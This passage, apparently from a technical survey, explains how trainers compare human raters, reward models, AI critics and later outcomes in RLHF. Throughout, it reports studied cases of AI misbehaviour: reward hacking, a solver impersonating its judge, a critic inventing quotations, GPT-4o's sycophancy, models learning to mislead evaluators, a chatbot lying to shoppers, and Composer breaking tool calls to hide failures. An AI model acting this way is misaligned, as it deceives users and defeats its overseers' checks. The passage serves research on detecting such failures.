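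Gorbett and colleagues also looked for signs that could help an auditor find the false agreements. One simple score ranks the jointly accepted claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. With one type of probe, 23% of the claims in the top tenth of this ranking were false agreements, compared with 10% of jointly accepted claims overall. A detector trained on labelled false agreements did better on the dataset it came from. On new datasets, it ranked a false agreement above a genuine one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading both models' activations worked no better than reading the better one's alone, so the useful signs came from each model's own uncertainty rather than from anything the two had in common.

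### Shared error in simulated surveys

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measures shared error in simulated opinion polls, using scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Zerhoudi asked six language models to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries would, then compared the results with real surveys. The error common to all six models made up 58% of the total error variance, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. For example, the models might overstate support for some policy by ten points everywhere.

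An error that is constant across countries disappears when one country's figure is subtracted from another's, so disagreement among the models identified bad estimates of differences between countries better than bad estimates for single countries. Given one bad estimate and one good one, the models disagreed more about the bad one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single countries. Shared error that varied between countries, about a fifth of the total variance, remained after the subtraction, and disagreement among the models did not reveal it. Comparing answers to the same prompt similarly removes a constant error from a reward.

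Zerhoudi then estimated each question's constant error from the real surveys of seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement among the six models didn't change, since the correction moved them all by the same amount. Applying corrections from other questions made the estimates worse, which suggests that the gain came from a real and stable bias. A trainer might likewise audit a panel of judges on some kinds of task and use the results to correct its scores on others, but only as far as the bias carries over. It carried over well between countries because the questions were identical.

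### How many outputs, and how often

Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized at about 200 to 300 items. The judges in that study were wrong on roughly a third of the items, so even the smaller samples contained dozens of errors per judge. The number of errors matters more than the number of items, so sources that seldom err need larger samples. In Shu's pilot, a test signal seemed to raise the effective number of judges, but the signal had made only five errors, all on programs by the same model. The effect disappeared in an experiment ten times as large, with a less accurate signal.

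If two sources are independent, the correlation measured on N wrong outputs will typically differ from zero by about 1/√N. A hundred wrong outputs are therefore enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, but detecting one of 0.1 takes about 400. A correlation of 0.1 can matter. In the earlier comparison of two possible partners for a source, it was enough to change which one was better.

Measuring false agreement directly takes more audits when it is rare. If both sources accept 20 of 1,000 wrong outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%. Finding 1,000 wrong outputs takes 5,000 audits if a fifth of outputs are wrong. Even if a sample of 300 wrong outputs contains no false agreement, the true rate could still be 1%. Several answers to the same prompt also provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, because they tend to contain the same mistake.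 Shu and Zerhoudi allow for this by resampling whole tasks or questions when they calculate their margins of error.

Estimates from agreement alone need even more data. With 1,000 outputs and the three independent sources in the example above, the estimated accuracy of the best source would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. About 145 audited outputs would give the same precision without assuming independence. Estimates are less precise when sources are weak. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which developed the three-source method, gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows with the fifth power of 1/x for the weakest source. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) analyses the additional error from dependence between sources, which a larger sample does not remove.

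All of these measurements go out of date during training, because reinforcement learning changes the outputs that the sources judge. Trainers therefore need to collect new samples from the current model regularly, and again whenever someone updates a judge or rewrites its instructions.

These repeats require more audits as the model improves. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 50% to 5%, finding 400 of them takes about 8,000 audits instead of 800. The trainer can reduce the number somewhat by auditing a larger fraction of the outputs that every source approves, where all the false agreements are, and a smaller fraction of the rest. The trainer then has to weight each audited output by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the estimated error rates will be wrong.

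## Comparing human ratings, reward models and AI critics in RLHF

In RLHF, a trainer can compare sources of feedback before and during training. Comparing them beforehand shows whether the human raters picked the better answers. During training, the model writes answers unlike those the raters saw, so the trainer must check whether the reward model still scores them sensibly.

### How often raters agree

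*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which two people comparing the same pair of answers typically agreed on the better one 60% to 75% of the time. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If every pair has a better answer and the raters are equally accurate and err independently, the earlier formula for agreement between two sources implies that 60% agreement corresponds to each rater being right about 72% of the time, and 75% agreement to about 85%.

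The same figures could arise without any mistakes. If 85% of people sincerely preferred one answer in each pair and 15% preferred the other, two people picked at random would also agree about 75% of the time. Trainers can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the minority made mistakes or has different preferences. If they handle both cases the same way, they will either keep mistaken labels or delete sincere ones.

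### A committee of reward models

One way to look for bad labels is to have other judges compare the same answers. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. They took eight high-scoring reward models from a public leaderboard and counted how many agreed with each human choice.

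| Reward models that backed the human label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

If each model were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would reject a correct label only about once in 65,000 pairs. The actual rate was 7.1%, so many of these labels are wrong, or the models share errors, or both. Yeh and colleagues had three people recheck 40 pairs from each row of the table and explain their choices. In the top row, the recheckers mostly agreed with the models, and 64% of the labels they overturned were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original rater had chosen the answer that suggested board games again.

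The harmlessness labels had a different problem. The recheckers could also answer "both are bad", and they often did for pairs on which the reward models disagreed. For instance, both answers might explain how to cheat in an exam. The original raters and the reward models had to pick one, so their disagreement came more from a badly posed question than from careless rating.

Plain mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where the recheckers disagreed with each other. In 37% they had different thresholds for good enough, in 29% they cared about different qualities, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as where to go on holiday. The samples were small, but they suggest that a label is usually wrong when every model disagrees with it, and that disagreement among people usually has other causes.

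Yeh and colleagues used this pattern to clean the dataset. They reversed the labels that no model agreed with, deleted the harmlessness pairs whose labels one to three models agreed with, and kept the rest. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the original and cleaned data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o rated the cleaned-data model's answers as better than or as good as the original-data model's on 77 of 100 prompts.

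This evaluation used GPT-4o's judgments as ground truth, and GPT-4o's errors may not be independent of the committee's. If both favor a certain style, cleaning the data would train the model toward that style and GPT-4o would score it higher. The human rechecks are better evidence, but they covered only 160 pairs. Yeh and colleagues got worse results when they cleaned the data with a committee of eight models trained on Anthropic-HH itself, possibly because those models had learned the dataset's errors.

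### Errors in answers rated flawless

An AI critic can point to a specific fault for a person to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in answers. They ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that one rater had marked as flawless. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time.

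The fourfold difference may have arisen because CriticGPT picked out answers that really had faults, or because its critiques led reviewers to mark down sound answers. The second is plausible because CriticGPT reported nonexistent problems more often than human reviewers did. A blind second rating of the same flagged answers would separate the two effects. Without it, the 24% reflects the combined judgment of a reviewer and CriticGPT, and their errors are not independent.

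The code experiments had more reliable ground truth because contractors deliberately put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and recorded them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per program. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. The contractors' records did not depend on any reward model, but they covered only bugs that a person could think of. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that natural errors differ from inserted ones, and that critics might introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

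### Raters who contradict themselves

A trainer can also compare the scores one rater gives on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for very similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, and in 20% of cases in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

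Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person gave very different scores to identical answers. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57% of the cases, and in 32% had formed a preference on the spot, based on what seemed important at that moment. Another 9% looked like confusion about the task, and only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the raters' inconsistency were random, removing the least consistent raters would have little effect on the average.

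The data doesn't show which of these verdicts was right, because it includes no correct harmfulness ratings to check them against. Consistent raters can also be inaccurate, as someone who gave every prompt 95 would be. Ratings near the top of the scale have less room to differ, which may account for part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a trainer has to ask some questions twice to identify those raters.

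### When a minority view is an outlier

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, look for bad labels without a second source. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels follow the standard preference formula and that a few are outliers. Each label i gets its own correction, δ_i, so the chance that the rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes

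P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + δ_i)))

A large correction allows the formula to fit a strange label without changing the answers' scores. With enough corrections the formula could fit any labels at all, so training adds a penalty of λ|δ_i| for each one, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a label that prefers A, the best correction is

δ_i = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (r(A) − r(B)))

The correction is above zero exactly when the current scores give the label a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, R3M treats a label as an outlier if its probability is below 20%. In ordinary training, a label pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 minus its probability, so a label with a probability of 5% has a pull of 0.95. R3M's correction raises the outlier's probability to 20%, which limits its pull to 0.8.

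Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on simulated robots, where the simulator supplied the true reward. This reward is an ideal standard because it doesn't depend on the labels' errors. With labels from a very noisy artificial rater, ordinary training brought a hopping robot to 36% of the performance possible with the true reward, and R3M brought it to 65%. For language models, Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers. R3M raised the share that Claude preferred to the starting model's answers from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries.

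R3M classified 1.2% of the Anthropic-HH labels as outliers, while 7.1% of the labels matched none of the preferences of Yeh and colleagues' eight models. R3M's figure may be lower because it evaluates each label with a model trained on the same labels, so an error that many raters make looks normal. The 1.2% figure also depends on the choice of λ.

The theoretical guarantee has a related limit, because part of its bound on the reward's error is proportional to s/n, where s is the number of outliers and n the number of labels. This part shrinks to zero only if the outliers' share of the data does too. If 5% of raters always preferred the more flattering answer, s would grow in proportion to n, and collecting more labels would not shrink this part of the bound.

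R3M also can't distinguish a mistake from an unpopular opinion. Suppose 15% of raters prefer short answers, and the scores reflect how people choose overall. Each label from this minority then has a probability of about 15%, and with λ = 0.8 R3M discounts them all. If the minority made up 25% of raters, R3M would discount none of their labels. R3M's treatment of a view therefore depends on how many raters hold it, which has no bearing on whether they misjudged the answers.

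Asking the rater further questions can help separate the two cases. A label is probably a mistake if the rater changes it on a second look or after learning a relevant fact. It more likely reflects the rater's values if they repeat it when the wording changes and take the same side on related prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect a real opinion, and representing genuine differences instead of averaging them away. They add that repetition can't reveal a rater who consistently reads the instructions in an unusual way, such as by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting". Yeh and colleagues' recheckers had to write down their reasons, which can expose such a reading.

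For factual questions, the trainer should check the facts regardless of the ratings. Only a minority of raters may have noticed an error, and the majority may have approved a wrong answer because it sounded confident.

### Why ensembles of reward models were not enough

Even with good labels, a reward model can fail on the unusual answers that training produces. In 2023, two groups tested ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, starting from the same pretrained language model and changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of turning the five scores into a reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. These invented scores show the difference:

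| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer that exploits all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Taking the mean of the five reward models' scores ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer. Both of the cautious rules for combining the scores rank it below the sound one, but no rule detects the answer that exploits all five models.

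A larger reward model provided both the training labels and the scores treated as true. The experimenters reversed a quarter of the labels at random. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score eventually fell with averaging across the ensemble, but not with either cautious rule. Ensembles raised the final score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

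These conditions favoured ensembles. Randomly reversing labels adds noise, and the larger model defined what counted as good, so the labels had none of the biases that human raters share.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. For any given task and model size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. During reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less and less about the trained model's answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. This growing disagreement is a useful warning for trainers. Ensembles that combined reward models from different pretraining runs also worked better than ensembles from a single run.

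Some exploits still worked because all the ensemble members made similar errors. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for general quality, and a chat assistant overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically by showing that an ensemble with a common bias steers training towards the policy that is best under the biased average.

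Eisenstein and colleagues' main ground truth was a larger reward model trained on the same data. They recognised that its errors might match those of the ensemble, so they also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 was a more independent check, though it may still have had preferences common to language models.

### Conflicts between the reward model and the base model

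In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) compare the reward model with the base model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. A good base model rarely writes bad answers, so a high reward for an answer it would hardly ever write is suspicious. But the reward model may also be right, in which case the language model could learn from the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that people review the answers on which the two models disagree most.

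Their measure for a single answer is called PACS. They sample eight answers to a prompt and record each one's reward and the logarithm of its probability under the base model. To put the two on the same scale, they subtract the mean over the eight answers and divide by the standard deviation:

PACS = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

An answer with a reward two standard deviations above the mean and a log-probability one standard deviation below its mean has a PACS of 3. Another measure, Kendall's tau, compares how the two models rank all the answers to a prompt. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and if the models order 10 the same way and 18 in opposite ways, tau is (10 − 18) / 28 = −0.29. The method selects prompts with a low tau and a high average PACS.

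In the safety experiment, the base model and the reward model were trained on different categories of harm, with only one in common. The reward model gave a high score to an answer that explained how to dump toxic waste secretly, although neither model had been trained on that category. GPT-4o or a stronger reward model, rather than people, labelled the selected answers, and the original reward model then learned from these labels. The table gives the results of GPT-4o's reviews at the strictest setting for conflict, as scored by the stronger reward model.

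| Reward model used in training | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Corrected on random answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Corrected on high-conflict answers | −3.53 | 3.31 |

These figures are weaker evidence when the stronger reward model both reviewed the answers and scored the final result, because it made the same errors in both roles and the scoring could not reveal them. The results with GPT-4o as the reviewer were similar, and they are stronger evidence because a different model did the scoring.

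Choosing the conflicts doesn't explain the whole gain, because random selection also improved when fewer answers were sent to GPT-4o. A looser setting sent more answers, yet the harm score was much worse, at 1.31. Random selection scored 2.04 with that same number of answers and −1.46 with fewer. PACS may also respond to length, since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, which tends to make longer answers look less likely.

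The method's main limitation is that it detects no conflict when the base model is likely to produce a bad answer and the reward model scores that answer highly. Liu and colleagues consider such agreement low-risk because they assume a strong base model. That assumption is least safe for errors both models learned from similar data.

### Dating the start of reward hacking

Trainers usually don't know when a model began to exploit its reward, which makes it hard to test a warning system. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known flaw to the reward. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each answer against written criteria. Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular layout, a blessing, or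 praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to follow instructions or answer medical questions, and it exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds. The measures were the gap between the reward and the judge's original score, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Because the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earned the bonus, both measures track how common the feature is. The date therefore marks when the shortcut spread, and quality may start to fall earlier or later.

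Features that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, probably because rewarding those answers for their quality also reinforced the features.

Wang and colleagues then tested detectors that were given the prompts, answers and rewards but not the judge's original scores. One, an AI agent, compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and narrowed down when. Another, a monitor, examined each training step separately.

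| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessings | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. The monitor missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help. A blessing at the end of one medical answer looks harmless, and only comparing answers over time reveals that nearly all of them have come to end with one. But the agent relied on late answers to recognise what had changed, so its accuracy in dating past hacking doesn't show how early it would detect hacking during a live run. All six runs contained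 hacking, so this comparison provides no false-alarm rate.

The ground truth here was the judge's score without the bonus. This excluded the added flaw, but any bias the judge already had still counted as quality. Separate benchmarks gave a more independent check. After training that rewarded self-praise, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the flaw. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without the flaw scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same patterns. A trainer who had used that judge as the held-out source would have missed the problem. People can have similar weaknesses, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 showed.

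### Training a critic against the model

In debate, the judge sees the critic's objections before setting the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

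In ordinary RLAIF, the model solved a mathematics problem and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in the model's favour. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, writing a short objection for the judge to read. If the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r. The experimenters had an automatic checker with the correct answers, but they used it only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run, where they trained the model directly on its results.

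| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading the critic's objection | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker. Kenton and colleagues gave more weight to what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as the reward rose, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the correlation persisted for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

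The solver trained without a critic learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with debate did not impersonate the judge or a critic, but it still took mathematical shortcuts.

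The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will exploit the judge by default, and they cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which a critic did so with spurious objections.

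The checker's errors were independent of the judge's, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of AI feedback in training. The test covers only final answers in mathematics, where a short objection can point to a definite mistake. A judge that has to weigh advice or values may be easier to persuade. The solver and the critic also share weights, so the critic may miss the same errors that the model can't recognise in its own solution.

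In preliminary trials, critics that stayed fixed while the solver learned were no better than no critic, and some were worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

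## Comparing immediate approval with later outcomes

Human raters, reward models and AI critics usually judge an answer as soon as it is written. Outcome data can include later events that none of them could have seen, such as a customer being overcharged a week after a developer approved a checkout patch.

Evidence about later outcomes is hard to turn into a reward. By the time it arrives, the developers may have replaced the model that produced the output. Most outputs leave no record of their outcome, because users don't report whether the advice worked. The cause of an outcome is often unclear, since people also discard good patches. The people who do report back are not a random sample. For example, customers complain about being overcharged much more often than about being undercharged.

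### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had several sources of feedback on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and trusted the wrong ones. It described the episode in the posts *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

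OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

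A weighted sum of rewards can hide a conflict between them. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total if the clicks have less than a third of the weight. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although the main signal still ranks the two correctly.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used for launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of users and compared their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded well,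 and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test added little independent evidence, because users' clicks had helped to train the model and the test then measured whether users liked the result. The testers' unease was the only warning, but it was vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much weight such a warning deserves in general.

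The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made clear a problem that the earlier checks had missed. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. Finding the fault through real use meant exposing the public to it, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI had said it focused too much on short-term feedback and had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

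### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far human approval can differ from correctness. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check each answer against a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to check each program, which they could run on their own tests. To establish which outputs were correct, the researchers used readers with no time limit for the answers and test suites averaging 34 tests per problem for the programs.

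The reading task used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. The programming task rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that people tended to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
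|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any run. False approvals are wrong answers that the human judges accepted, and the percentages cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the suite, but its clearer layout made the mistake easier to find.

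When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

Later work has weakened the reading result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. Training could therefore reward little except sounding right. They repeated the run with the general reward model, gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with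 it.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs counts against this. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or the way it reasoned may therefore have mattered too. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the training on programs, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

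The human ratings are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained on rewards from a source that lacked the relevant facts, but they are much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has access to those facts.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

A rater who has read everything may still lack evidence if an answer's value depends on what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see whether any of the three on offer has it. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy and rates the service.

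With immediate feedback, the rating comes before the outcome of the purchase is known, so it depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by lying. With hindsight feedback, the rater first sees a simulated outcome. A language model simulates this outcome from the facts about the product, without the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the lie may persuade the customer to buy it, but before giving a rating, the rater learns that the television lacks this feature.

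No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better conversation in each of 10,000 pairs. Liang and colleagues scored the result for the customer separately:

- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement
- 0 for buying nothing
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

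Training Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback raised satisfaction almost to the maximum, but the average score fell to −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the average score was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, then rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

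| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings gave no reason to prefer either chatbot, although one was misleading its customers. The same people gave both sets of ratings, so the difference came from the new information.

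Outcomes were unusually easy to use in this experiment because each customer had a clear requirement and the result was available at once. A user who asks whether to change careers may wait years for a result and never learn what the alternative would have brought. Even in the shop, customers who bought nothing received no new information, so their second ratings could not show when the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

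### Patches that maintainers would reject

For code, a review by a project's maintainers lies between immediate approval and a real outcome. Maintainers know how the project works and what tends to cause trouble later, but they still judge a patch before anybody uses it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software faults. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

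METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also gave them 47 human patches that had already been merged into the projects' main code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

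Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and the test suite was wrong to accept them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure, so the result does not show that half of the patches were faulty. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

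The study's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient, and asked them to overlook missing tests. But the models could not revise their work after a review, whereas human programmers usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models. Pass rates rose faster than acceptance rates from one model to the next, but this trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that led the field when they were released.

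### Training on live responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model Composer directly on users' responses, in a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then checks the new version on benchmarks and releases it if the results are good. Users typically respond to an edit within an hour, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training.

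Composer learned two ways to exploit this arrangement. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a fixed format, called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

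A hypothetical example shows why the first exploit increased the model's reward. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for an edit that the user keeps and −1 for a rejected edit. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt receives −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives no penalty. Now suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and the other 40 are hard, with a 20% success rate. Honest attempts produce 62 good edits and a recorded success rate of 62%. If the model breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, the number of good edits falls to 54, but the recorded success rate rises to 90%.

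Both of these exploits kept the user's verdict out of the record, and neither required Composer to deceive a user about the quality of its code. This limits Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated environment, so that each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. The model, as well as users, can influence which outcomes are recorded, so a trainer should monitor the share of outputs with no recorded outcome. A sudden rise in that share is a warning even if the recorded outcomes are improving.

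### When an outcome only repeats approval

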